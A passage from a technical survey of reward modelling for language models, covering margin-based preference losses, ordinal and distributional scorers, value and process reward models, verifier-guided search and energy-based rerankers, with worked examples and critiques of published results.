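Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared the losses in DPO, using differences between UltraFeedback ratings as m. The resulting models were about equally accurate as scorers (71.2% with the plain loss, 71.9% with the additive one and 72.1% with the scaled one), but they differed more as generators. A separate reward model rated the additive model's responses above the plain model's 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the scaled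 model. A loss can therefore train a better generator without producing a noticeably more accurate scorer.

Some developers with large datasets have gone back to the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In the *Llama 2* experiments, the margin helped mainly on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger margins hurt accuracy on similar pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. The 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses the plain loss. Lambert observes that margins are used more heavily in DPO and related methods.

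### What a margin does to the unit of the score

Under the plain loss, the best gap equals the log-odds of the preference. An additive margin changes this. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and the loss applies m = 1 whichever response an annotator picks. If Δr is now A's score minus B's, the expected loss is

−0.7 · log σ(Δr − 1) − 0.3 · log σ(−Δr − 1)

Setting the slope to zero gives

0.7 · σ(1 − Δr) = 0.3 · σ(1 + Δr)

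which holds at a gap of about 1.43. The true log-odds are 0.85. Anyone who converts the gap of 1.43 into a probability with σ will get 81% instead of 70%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Annotators who prefer A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | σ of that gap | Best gap, m = 3 | σ of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 59% | 1.55 | 83% |
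| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 81% | 3.29 | 96% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 96% | 5.08 | 99% |

The gaps stay in the same order, so the change doesn't show up in pairwise accuracy. With m = 1, the margin adds 0.17 to the gap at 55% and 0.90 at 90%, so dividing every gap by the same number doesn't recover the log-odds.

The inflated gaps also conflict with one another. If 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then 84% prefer A to C. Without a margin, the two smaller gaps of 0.85 add up to the larger one, about 1.69. With m = 1, the best gaps are 1.43, 1.43 and 2.53, but the first two add up to 2.86, so the scorer can't match all three.

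The hinge loss removes even more information. With m = 1, a gap of 1 minimizes the expected loss whether 55% or 95% of annotators prefer A.

If the weight m is the same for both label directions, it multiplies the whole expected loss, so a scaled loss leaves the best gap at the true log-odds. But real grades may not be symmetric. If the 70% who prefer A call it much better (m = 3) and the 30% who prefer B call it slightly better (m = 1), the weighted votes are 2.1 and 0.3. The best gap is then log 7, or 1.95, which σ converts to 87.5%, A's share of the vote when stronger preferences count for more.

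Soft labels, another option that Afsharrad and colleagues tested, give each grade a target probability p:

−p · log σ(Δr) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δr)

With target probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four preference grades, the best score gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These gaps are finite, and applying σ to them recovers the targets, but the developer chose the targets by hand.

### Margins without graded labels

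Most preference datasets have no grades, so some methods use a model to estimate the strength of each preference. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and used their average score gap as the margin. (The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

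The average gap helped identify bad labels. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average gaps, but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Adding a margin alone did not stop the scorer from overfitting to wrong labels. Results were more stable when the researchers also flipped or softened the suspect labels.

A margin of this kind changes the score differently from the margins in *Llama 2*, because its sign flips when the label does. If the ten models estimate that A leads B by 0.85, they also estimate that B leads A by −0.85. The expected loss is then lowest at

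Δr = true log-odds + estimated gap

For the pair with 70% agreement, correct estimates would give a gap of 0.85 + 0.85, or about 1.69. Every gap would double, so dividing by two would restore the log-odds. But any errors in the estimates would be added to the new scores.

In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compute the margin from the scorer's own language-model layer instead of a group of reward models. The margin is the log-probability this layer gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. They trained scorers for role-playing dialogue on fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs per quality. Accuracy at judging whether a character's knowledge was consistent rose from 56.5% with the plain loss to 65.0% with the margin, and to 68.6% when training also preserved the model's ability to write dialogue.

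By the same algebra, the best score gap is now the log-odds of the preference plus the difference in log-probability. A response can score higher because the model assigns its wording a higher probability, regardless of whether people prefer it. This may help in role-play, where a likely reply often fits the character, but σ of the gap no longer predicts human preference.

People can also provide information about strength without assigning grades. Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger: A over B, or C over D? The loss uses the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

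−log σ(Δr_strong − Δr_weak)

Training treats Δr_weak, the reward gap for the weaker preference, as a constant at each step, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the order of that pair. The two pairs of responses can come from different prompts, since each prompt's offset cancels when one reward in a pair is subtracted from the other. Labels that compare the strength of two preferences provide direct evidence about whether a larger gap represents a larger improvement, which ordinary pairwise labels do not.

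In their main experiment, the researchers derived such labels from UltraFeedback ratings and matched preferences at random. The correlation between the models' score gaps and the rating differences rose from 0.29 with plain DPO to 0.36, while pairwise accuracy stayed at 71%.

A second version compared every preference with two weaker ones. Accuracy rose to 80%, but the correlation fell to 0.24. The accuracy gain remained when the researchers replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, so it probably came from how they sampled the pairs. Because the ratings in UltraFeedback come from language models, these correlations do not show how well the gaps match human judgments of strength.

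### Ordinal models with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that additive, scaled and soft-label losses are flawed because they are not based on a model of how people assign grades. Developers must therefore choose the margins, weights or target probabilities by hand, and choose again whenever the grades change. For example, a developer might count "much better" three times as much as "slightly better" without a principled reason for that ratio.

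Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. It places the score gap on a line and divides the line into grades with thresholds. For any threshold ζ,

P(grade above ζ) = σ(Δr − ζ)

The probability of a grade is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at its two ends. With three grades for each side and one for "about equal", there are six thresholds. Suppose they are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's score is 1 higher than B's. The model then gives a 12% chance that an annotator calls A much better, 26% for better, 24% for slightly better and 20% for about equal. The remaining 18% is split among the grades that favour B.

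The gap still has a meaning in log-odds, but only relative to a threshold. Here a gap of 1 means a 62% chance that an annotator prefers A to any degree. With a single threshold at zero, as in the Bradley-Terry model, it would mean a 73% chance.

Training learns the scores and thresholds together. As with the plain loss, once every training pair is on the right side of its thresholds, scaling them up together with the scores keeps lowering the loss. The researchers therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, and its strength partly determines the unit of the score.

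The criticism of additive margins is somewhat overstated, because an additive loss with m = ζ is the negative log of the probability that the grade is above ζ. The additive and ordinal losses are therefore identical for the top grade, "much better", but they differ for lower grades. With the thresholds above, a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 5 has an ordinal loss of 4.0, because the gap is far too large for that grade, while its additive loss with m = 0.5 is only 0.01. Additive margins set a lower limit on the gap for each grade but no upper limit, and the limits are fixed by hand.

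The researchers tested three ordinal versions to see whether a fuller model of grading produces better scorers. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds for preferences in both directions, while the asymmetric version learns them separately. The all-threshold version adds up a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap. The table shows the reported accuracies, averaged over three base models and two training datasets.

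| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 71.1% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Additive margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 69.1% |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 66.8% |

The symmetric version had the highest average and came first in seven of the twelve settings. But the other two ordinal versions did worse than the additive and scaled losses, which use hand-picked numbers. The asymmetric version can represent everything the symmetric one can, so learning the thresholds from data is evidently not enough to produce a better scorer.

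Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the symmetric model could predict the grades. On 448 held-out pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. Always answering "about equal" would be exactly right on 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference and within one grade on 55%, so the model had learned something about preference strength, but not much.

With thresholds fitted afterwards, scorers trained with the older losses did much worse, getting 11% to 16% exactly right. Always giving the same answer gets 22%, which suggests a problem with the fitting. Moving the thresholds cannot shrink score gaps that are too large, so a fairer test would also have rescaled the scores.

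The paper's most striking result has a similar problem, because it compares score gaps from two scorers with different units. When the plain Bradley-Terry scorer ordered a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average gap was 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the symmetric ordinal scorer. The researchers interpret this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but the penalty on thresholds tends to keep the ordinal scores small. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the units.

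Learned thresholds seem to help when annotators use the scale differently. When the researchers shifted every training grade by one level, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades.

### A distribution over quality levels

The thresholds above apply to the gap between two responses, so they leave the offset free. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead gives each response a probability for every quality level from 1 to 9. The scorer reads these from the language model's probabilities for the digits "1" to "9", rescaled to add up to 1. The chance that A beats B is

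P(A beats B) = Σ p_A(i) · p_B(j), over all levels with i > j

Training makes this probability as high as possible for the preferred response. The final score is the average level, weighted by the probabilities.

A bounded scale does not by itself make scores comparable between prompts. The formula gives 100% when A is certain to be a 3 and B a 2, and also when A is certain to be an 8 and B a 7. The method therefore has an optional second step that uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to move probability towards levels 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3.

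The researchers tested both versions on 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts had selected. Without the quality labels, the scorer generally put good responses above 5 and bad ones below 5, perhaps because the language model already associated higher digits with better quality. With the labels, the scores moved to 7–9 for good responses and 1–3 for bad ones.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. On role-playing data, pairwise accuracy was 70.4% with plain Bradley-Terry, 71.0% with a scaled loss, 71.3% with the distribution alone, and 72.1% with the distribution and quality labels. (The paper calls the scaled baseline "BT with margin", but this method multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10.) After the researchers added general preference data, the scaled loss (75.3%) beat the distribution alone (74.4%), but the distribution with quality labels was still the best (75.8%).

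Predicting human ratings directly is a simpler way to fix the scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a scorer to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, by minimising squared error. It achieved 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7% from the scaled loss, and its predictions typically stayed within the 0–4 range. Their best pairwise model's scores on the same benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

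## Value models that predict eventual success

A rating from 0 to 4 gets its meaning from the people who wrote the rating instructions. A value model's score gets its meaning from a generator. It predicts the expected final reward if that generator continues from a partial response, or prefix:

V(x, prefix) = E[r(x, y)], where y begins with the prefix and generator π writes the rest

When the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial solution is the probability that π will reach the correct answer from there. A value of 0.4 means that π would succeed in 40% of attempts, which anyone who can run π can check.

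A reward model scores only the text that already exists. The expected final reward, which a value model estimates, equals that score at the last token because nothing is left to write.

### Counting continuations

The direct way to measure a value is to cut a response at some point, let the generator finish it many times, and count the successes. Suppose 6 of 16 continuations end in the right answer. The estimate is 6/16 = 0.375, with a standard error of

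√(0.375 · 0.625 / 16) ≈ 0.12

The true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.55. Halving the error would take 64 continuations.

Repeating that for every new prefix would take too much computation, so developers train a network on the outcomes. One continuation per prefix, labelled 1 for success or 0 for failure, is enough, because the network can pool what it learns from similar prefixes. If the true success rate is p and the network predicts v, the expected squared error is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which is lowest at v = p. The expected cross-entropy, −p · log v − (1 − p) · log(1 − v), is also lowest there.

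*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset built this way. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 14 responses from four DeepSeek models of different sizes and cut each response at four random points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then wrote one continuation from each cut, and a program labelled each result correct, incorrect or unfinished. The value model learned to predict that label from every position in the continuation, since the text after any position is also a continuation by the same generator. The researchers dropped about a tenth of the problems because all 56 continuations failed. This removed unanswerable questions but also the hardest valid ones, which may make the model too optimistic about hard problems, though calibration can correct some of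 that.

Bootstrapping avoids waiting for the end of each continuation. It relies on the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later:

V(prefix) = Σ π(a | prefix) · V(prefix + a), over all possible next tokens a

Training can use the value model's own later estimate as the target, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the model estimates a 0.45 probability of success for a prefix and 0.60 after the next token, but the continuation fails. Training on the outcome pulls the 0.45 towards 0, bootstrapping pulls it towards 0.60, and an equal mix pulls it towards 0.30. Bootstrapped targets vary less than single outcomes, but if the 0.60 was wrong, the error carries over to the earlier estimate.

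### The same prefix has many values

Suppose prefix A sets up a clever substitution and prefix B begins a long routine calculation. A weak generator might succeed 10% of the time from A and 60% from B, while a strong one might succeed 95% of the time from A and 80% from B. Changing the generator therefore changes the values of the same prefixes and, unlike an offset, can reverse their ranking.

A value can be interpreted only if the generator and its settings are specified. Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted unfinished responses as failures, so raising the length limit could increase a prefix's value even if the prefix and the model stayed the same.

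Wang, Zhou and colleagues' value model predicts the success of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but they also used it to guide larger ones. The generators wrote in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the blocks with the highest values were kept. Compared with a plain majority vote over the same number of responses, this guidance raised accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 39.7% to 45.7% for the 1.5-billion model and from 50.5% to 56.4% for the 7-billion model. For the 14-billion model, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 61.0%, and on one of the four competitions it fell from 67.0% to 59.6%. The larger models also had smaller sampling budgets, so the gain did not shrink purely because the value model was mismatched to the generator. Still, they recommend training new value models on continuations from generators about as capable as the ones being guided.

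*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that process reward models transfer poorly between generators and tasks, and that whether search or best-of-N works better depends on both the scorer and the generator. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), labels from continuations are quick to collect but don't generalise beyond the generator that wrote the continuations. Human labels cost more but aren't tied to one generator.

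### V0: the generator's record as an input

This dependence is especially awkward in reinforcement learning, where the generator changes with every update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, trains a value model alongside the generator so that the value estimates reflect the current generator. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the generator in the value model's input, using a list of 256 earlier prompts and whether the generator succeeded on each. When the generator improves, the list changes but the value model's weights stay the same.

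V0 has three parts. A frozen embedding model turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. A trained adapter converts these into a fixed set of features. TabPFN, a pretrained model for small tables, then uses the 256 rows of features and results to predict the result for a new prompt.

Because some generators are much stronger than others, a network trained only to predict success could lower its loss by outputting each generator's average success rate, regardless of the prompt. To prevent this, V0's training adds a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of prompts from the same generator's record, one solved and one failed. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so outputting the generator's average for both does not lower it. A cross-entropy term sets the overall level of the predictions. In a test of design choices, V0 ranked a solved prompt above a failed one 70.5% of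 the time with both terms, 68.6% with cross-entropy alone, and 57.8% with the Bradley-Terry loss alone.

In the main experiments, the researchers followed three generators through about 247 training checkpoints each and measured the true success rate on each prompt from ten attempts. The table shows the results on prompts that never appeared in training. The ordinary value model has the generator's architecture with a scalar output, and the researchers retrained it at every step.

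| Generator | Solved above failed, V0 | Solved above failed, ordinary | Squared error, V0 | Squared error, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0% | 56.0% | 0.139 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.9% | 51.2% | 0.138 | 0.474 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 52.7% | 0.165 | 0.583 |

The ordinary value models did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which would have a squared error of at most 0.25. V0's squared error of 0.14 was well below that limit, but it still corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. V0 was better at tracking progress. Given one prompt and two checkpoints of the same generator, it identified the more successful one 80% to 90% of the time.

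V0 scores a prompt before the generator has written any text, so it cannot choose between two responses to the same prompt. It can help decide which generator should answer a prompt, or which prompts should get more attempts during training. The V0 paper reports much weaker results for a 72-billion-parameter reward model, but that model had to score prompts without responses, which it was not trained to do.

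### V0.5: checking the prediction against a few attempts

Reinforcement learning compares each response's reward with the generator's average reward on that prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates this average from a group of responses, often 16, and needs no value model. V0 predicts the average in advance, but its prediction may be wrong on an unfamiliar prompt. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two estimates.

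Their rewards are 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a success probability of 0.6 becomes an expected reward of 0.2. Let V be V0's prediction on this scale and m the average reward of k responses. The variance of m is at most 1/k, so V0.5 treats a squared difference up to that size as noise and anything beyond it as evidence of an error in V:

D = max(0, (m − V)² − 1/k)

w = D / (D + 1/k)

baseline = w · m + (1 − w) · V

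Suppose V is 0.2 and there are four responses. If two succeed, m is 0 and the squared difference between V and m is 0.04, well below 1/4, so the weight w is 0 and the baseline stays at 0.2. If only one succeeds, m is −0.5 and the squared difference is 0.49, so D is 0.24, w is 0.49, and the baseline drops to −0.14. A conflict like this also triggers extra responses, two at a time, up to a total of 16.

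The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with this method and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It learned faster than with GRPO and ended more than 10% ahead on some benchmarks. The method also beat GRPO with fixed groups of four or eight responses, compared with GRPO's sixteen, but training failed to converge with groups of one or two. A single failure gives m = −1. The difference between this and V = 0.2 is 1.2, which exceeds the noise limit of 1, so V0.5 partly discards a prediction that may have been good.

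The formula can average m and V because both estimate the same quantity for the same generator. Replacing V with a pairwise reward model's score would make m − V meaningless.

### Promising steps and correct steps

Developers use "process reward model" for two kinds of model. One is a value model that scores a response after each step, and the other judges whether the step itself is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes both usages and adopts the second. Its labels stop at the first error because it's unclear what would make a later step correct.

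A step's correctness score and its value can disagree in either direction. A step may contain an arithmetic slip that the generator corrects two lines later, so the step is wrong but its value is high. Or every line so far may be true, but the value is low because the chosen method leads to an integral that the generator can't solve. Lambert similarly points out that step labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

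Continuations are also an easy way to label steps as correct or incorrect, which causes confusion. The usual rule marks a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the generator succeeds 10% of the time from a given step, the rule marks that step as correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With sixteen continuations, this rises to 81%. The label therefore depends on the generator and the number of continuations.

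*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human judgments of the same steps, using seven Qwen models to write the continuations. The labels agreed with people on 61% to 67% of steps. Using a stronger generator did not help. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human ones less well than labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. The paper improved the labels by having a judge identify continuations that succeed only by correcting the step in question, and counting these as failures. Together with a training method that revises doubtful labels, this raised the scorer's F1 at finding errors from 30.4 to 57.4.

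Xie and colleagues describe the original labels as noisy, which is true if the model is meant to score whether each step is correct. But a value model predicts eventual success, so a high label is right for a flawed step that the generator usually repairs.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the choice of labels affects each use. They trained scorers from the same base model and tested them on ProcessBench and with best-of-8 sampling. On ProcessBench, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its F1 combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on flawless ones. In best-of-8 sampling, the scorer picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how many picks had the correct final answer.

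| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, but the reversal is consistent with how the labels are made. Continuation labels reward any step that leads to a right answer, while human labels penalise bad reasoning even when the answer is right. On solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, a scorer trained on human labels located the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of continuation labels.

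### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single number per response, so someone has to decide how to combine the step scores. Take two solutions with three steps each:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Last step | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.614 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A wins by product and by last step, and B wins by minimum. The scorer hasn't changed, and nor have the solutions.

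The right rule for combining step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum, which scores a solution by its weakest step, is also reasonable. Values already include the chance that later steps succeed, so multiplying them counts that chance repeatedly. A solution whose value stays at 0.9 would get a product of 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty, even though its chance of success never changed. The minimum is also misleading for values, because it can penalize a solution for early doubt that later steps resolved. The last value takes account of the whole response and, since the response is finished, doesn't depend on what the generator would do next.

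In experiments by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, using the last step's score worked clearly better than using the product or minimum of the step scores for scorers trained on continuations. For scorers trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) used the last step's score in a best-of-N test and found that the process reward model beat a model trained only on whole solutions, with a gap that widened as N grew. Some scorers behave like outcome models even when the rule is meant to weigh every step. In four public process reward models, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

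Published comparisons don't always use the same rule to combine step scores for every scorer. In a best-of-8 comparison by Xie and colleagues, most scorers use the mean, but one uses the minimum and another uses the sum, which tends to favour longer solutions. Any difference between those scorers may be partly due to the rule.

### Search with imperfect values

Scores for partial responses make it possible to abandon bad attempts early. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a toy task in which a generator writes D random bits and the only acceptable output is all zeros. Checking only complete strings takes 2^D · D generator calls on average. If a perfect checker tests after each bit whether the string can still succeed, the average falls to 2D. For D = 20, checking after each bit reduces the average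 from about 21 million calls to 40.

Exact values would do even more. Suppose the search picks each next token with probability proportional to

π(a | prefix) · V(prefix + a)

The products of each next token's original probability and V(prefix + a) add up to V(prefix), by the averaging identity behind bootstrapping, so each step multiplies the chosen token's probability by V(prefix + a) / V(prefix). Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, and the response's probability becomes the generator's original probability times the final reward, divided by the value of the prompt. If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the search produces only correct responses, in the same relative proportions as the generator.

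Estimated values needn't satisfy the identity, so the cancellation fails and small errors accumulate. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with a generator that writes a, b and c at random, where a response is valid if it contains no c. The value estimates are exact except after an a, where they are too high by a fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, the search writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a response of 100 letters, the excess is about half a standard deviation and hard to notice. In 10,000 letters it is nearly five standard deviations, so the responses look almost nothing like a fair sample. In general, the distortion grows with ε times the square root of the length until it can grow no further. (Every response in this example is still valid, so the damage is to variety and not to correctness.)

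Their remedy, VGB, lets the search delete its latest token as well as add a new one. The chance of deleting is proportional to the current prefix's estimated value, and the chance of adding a token is proportional to the product above. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and the search has access to the exact reward of finished responses, those responses come arbitrarily close to the correct distribution, however long they are. The basic version's running time grows with roughly the cube of the length. If the estimates are accurate only on average, there is a weaker guarantee that typical correct responses don't become much rarer than they should be.

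Yu, Li and Wang (2025) ran larger experiments without such a correction in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used beam search, which writes several candidates for the next step, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and repeats. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows beam search's gain or loss in coverage, in percentage points, compared with sampling the same number of solutions independently, using a 7-billion-parameter generator on the MATH benchmark.

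| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance helps everywhere with one solution but hurts everywhere with 32, and mostly hurts more on harder problems, although the search also wrote eight candidates per solution at each step. In 77% to 89% of the value-guided failures, the search reached a step where at least one partial solution could still have succeeded, but it kept none of those. The table doesn't cleanly compare value with step correctness, because the process reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels also come from continuations.

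These losses may not conflict with the gains that Wang, Zhou and colleagues found at budgets of up to 256 responses, because the two results were measured differently. The losses were in coverage, which gives full credit if any of 32 answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single final answer, chosen by a majority vote weighted by value. When they chose the highest-valued response instead, search no longer helped. They also scored long blocks, and accuracy declined when they used shorter blocks, which required using the value model more often.

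Better accuracy on held-out prefixes doesn't guarantee better search. Botta and colleagues trained small checkers to spot errors while a code model wrote test cases, and the search erased four tokens whenever a checker flagged an error. The simplest checker was 96% accurate and increased the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66.0% to 71.4%. Deeper checkers were 97% accurate, but with them the share was only 68.4% to 69.9%.

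## Energy-based scorers

Anyone who can run the generator can check a value estimate by counting successes. An energy has no direct check of this kind. It is low when a response fits its prompt well and high when it fits badly, and it defines a probability for every possible response y to a prompt x:

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ exp(−E(x, y′)), over all possible responses y′

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need its own run of the model.

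Choosing among responses to one prompt doesn't require Z(x), because it cancels in the ratio:

p(A|x) / p(B|x) = exp(E(x, B) − E(x, A))

If three responses have energies of 2, 3 and 5, the first is 2.7 times as probable as the second and 20 times as probable as the third. Adding 100 to the energy of every response to the prompt does not change their probabilities, because Z(x) shrinks by the same factor as the numerators.

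*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that picking the lowest energy can make sense even when the energy doesn't define valid probabilities. This can easily happen with text. If responses can have any length and the energy has an upper bound, infinitely many responses each add at least a fixed positive amount to the sum Z(x), making it infinite.

The name "energy-based" covers two quite different designs. One assigns an energy to a text. The other is added to an existing reward model and assigns an energy to each possible score for a text.

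### Reranking translations

An early example of an energy over text comes from machine translation. A translation system usually outputs the result of beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. *Energy-Based Reranking* (Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues, 2020) instead drew 100 sample translations of each German sentence in a test set and scored them with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Beam search scored 33.9, while always picking the best sample would have scored 67.5. The samples included good translations, but the system's own probabilities ranked them poorly.

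Real users have no reference translation, so the researchers trained an energy model to predict the BLEU order without one. For two samples, h with the higher BLEU score and l with the lower, the loss is

max(0, α · (BLEU_h − BLEU_l) + E(h) − E(l))

This is the hinge loss with energies in place of rewards and a margin proportional to the BLEU difference. The researchers set α to 10. They computed the energy of a translation with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. A small output network turned BERT's hidden state for each token into a number, and the energy was the average of these numbers.

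Choosing the lowest-energy sample raised BLEU from 33.9 to 37.6 for German to English, about a ninth of the gap to the best sample, and from 7.1 to 10.5 for Sinhala to English. A version that scored the translation without the source sentence reached 35.7 for German to English. It could penalize clumsy English but could not detect fluent mistranslations, because that requires comparing the translation with the source.

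The researchers also trained this source-blind version with noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which trains a model to distinguish real data from samples of a known noise distribution. NCE did worse than the hinge loss on eight of nine translation tasks and worse than plain beam search on two. A likely reason is that a reranker only has to rank machine translations, which is a different task from distinguishing them from human ones.

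### EORM: an energy for worked solutions

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, applied the idea to mathematics. Their Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM) reads a problem with a complete worked solution and returns one energy. The training labels record only whether the final answer is right. For each problem, the loss averages this term over every pair of a correct solution y₊ and an incorrect one y₋:

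log(1 + exp(E(y₊) − E(y₋)))

Writing r for −E gives

log(1 + exp(−(r(y₊) − r(y₋)))) = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model with the same architecture and training pairs would therefore learn the same function with the opposite sign.

EORM is a transformer with two layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. Those settings imply roughly 600 million parameters, a third of them in the table that converts tokens into numbers. The generators whose solutions it scores have seven or eight billion parameters. Five of these generators wrote 256 solutions to each training problem from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), producing about 15 million labelled solutions.

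In the tests, each generator wrote 256 solutions to every new problem, and EORM picked the one with the lowest energy. The table gives the share of correct answers. For the "unseen" columns, the researchers trained EORM without any solutions from the generator being tested.

| Generator | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, EORM | GSM8K, unseen | MATH, alone | MATH, EORM | MATH, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
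| Mistral 7B | 42.9% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 12.9% | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 75.6% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 21.8% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 36.2% | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 90.7% | 76.6% | 28.9% | 63.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 63.8% |

The gains are large, but the table doesn't show how much of them comes from the energies, since it has no results for a majority vote over the same 256 solutions. That omission is serious because a majority vote beat all three scorers in the best-of-8 test of process reward models described earlier.

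EORM also helped much less with a generator whose solutions weren't in its training data. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, it didn't help at all. (The paper's discussion describes this result as a rise from 42.9%, but that is Mistral's baseline.) On four other sets of exam and competition problems, with 64 solutions per problem, Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 49.9% with the full EORM, but only to 40.5% with an EORM trained without Llama 3's solutions.

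### What the energy view adds

Flipping the sign of EORM's energy turns it into an ordinary reward model, so the energy view adds nothing for training or ranking. EORM differs from most chat reward models because its labels record whether answers are correct instead of which answers are preferred. These labels give the energy gap a definite meaning, which can be derived from the loss formula.

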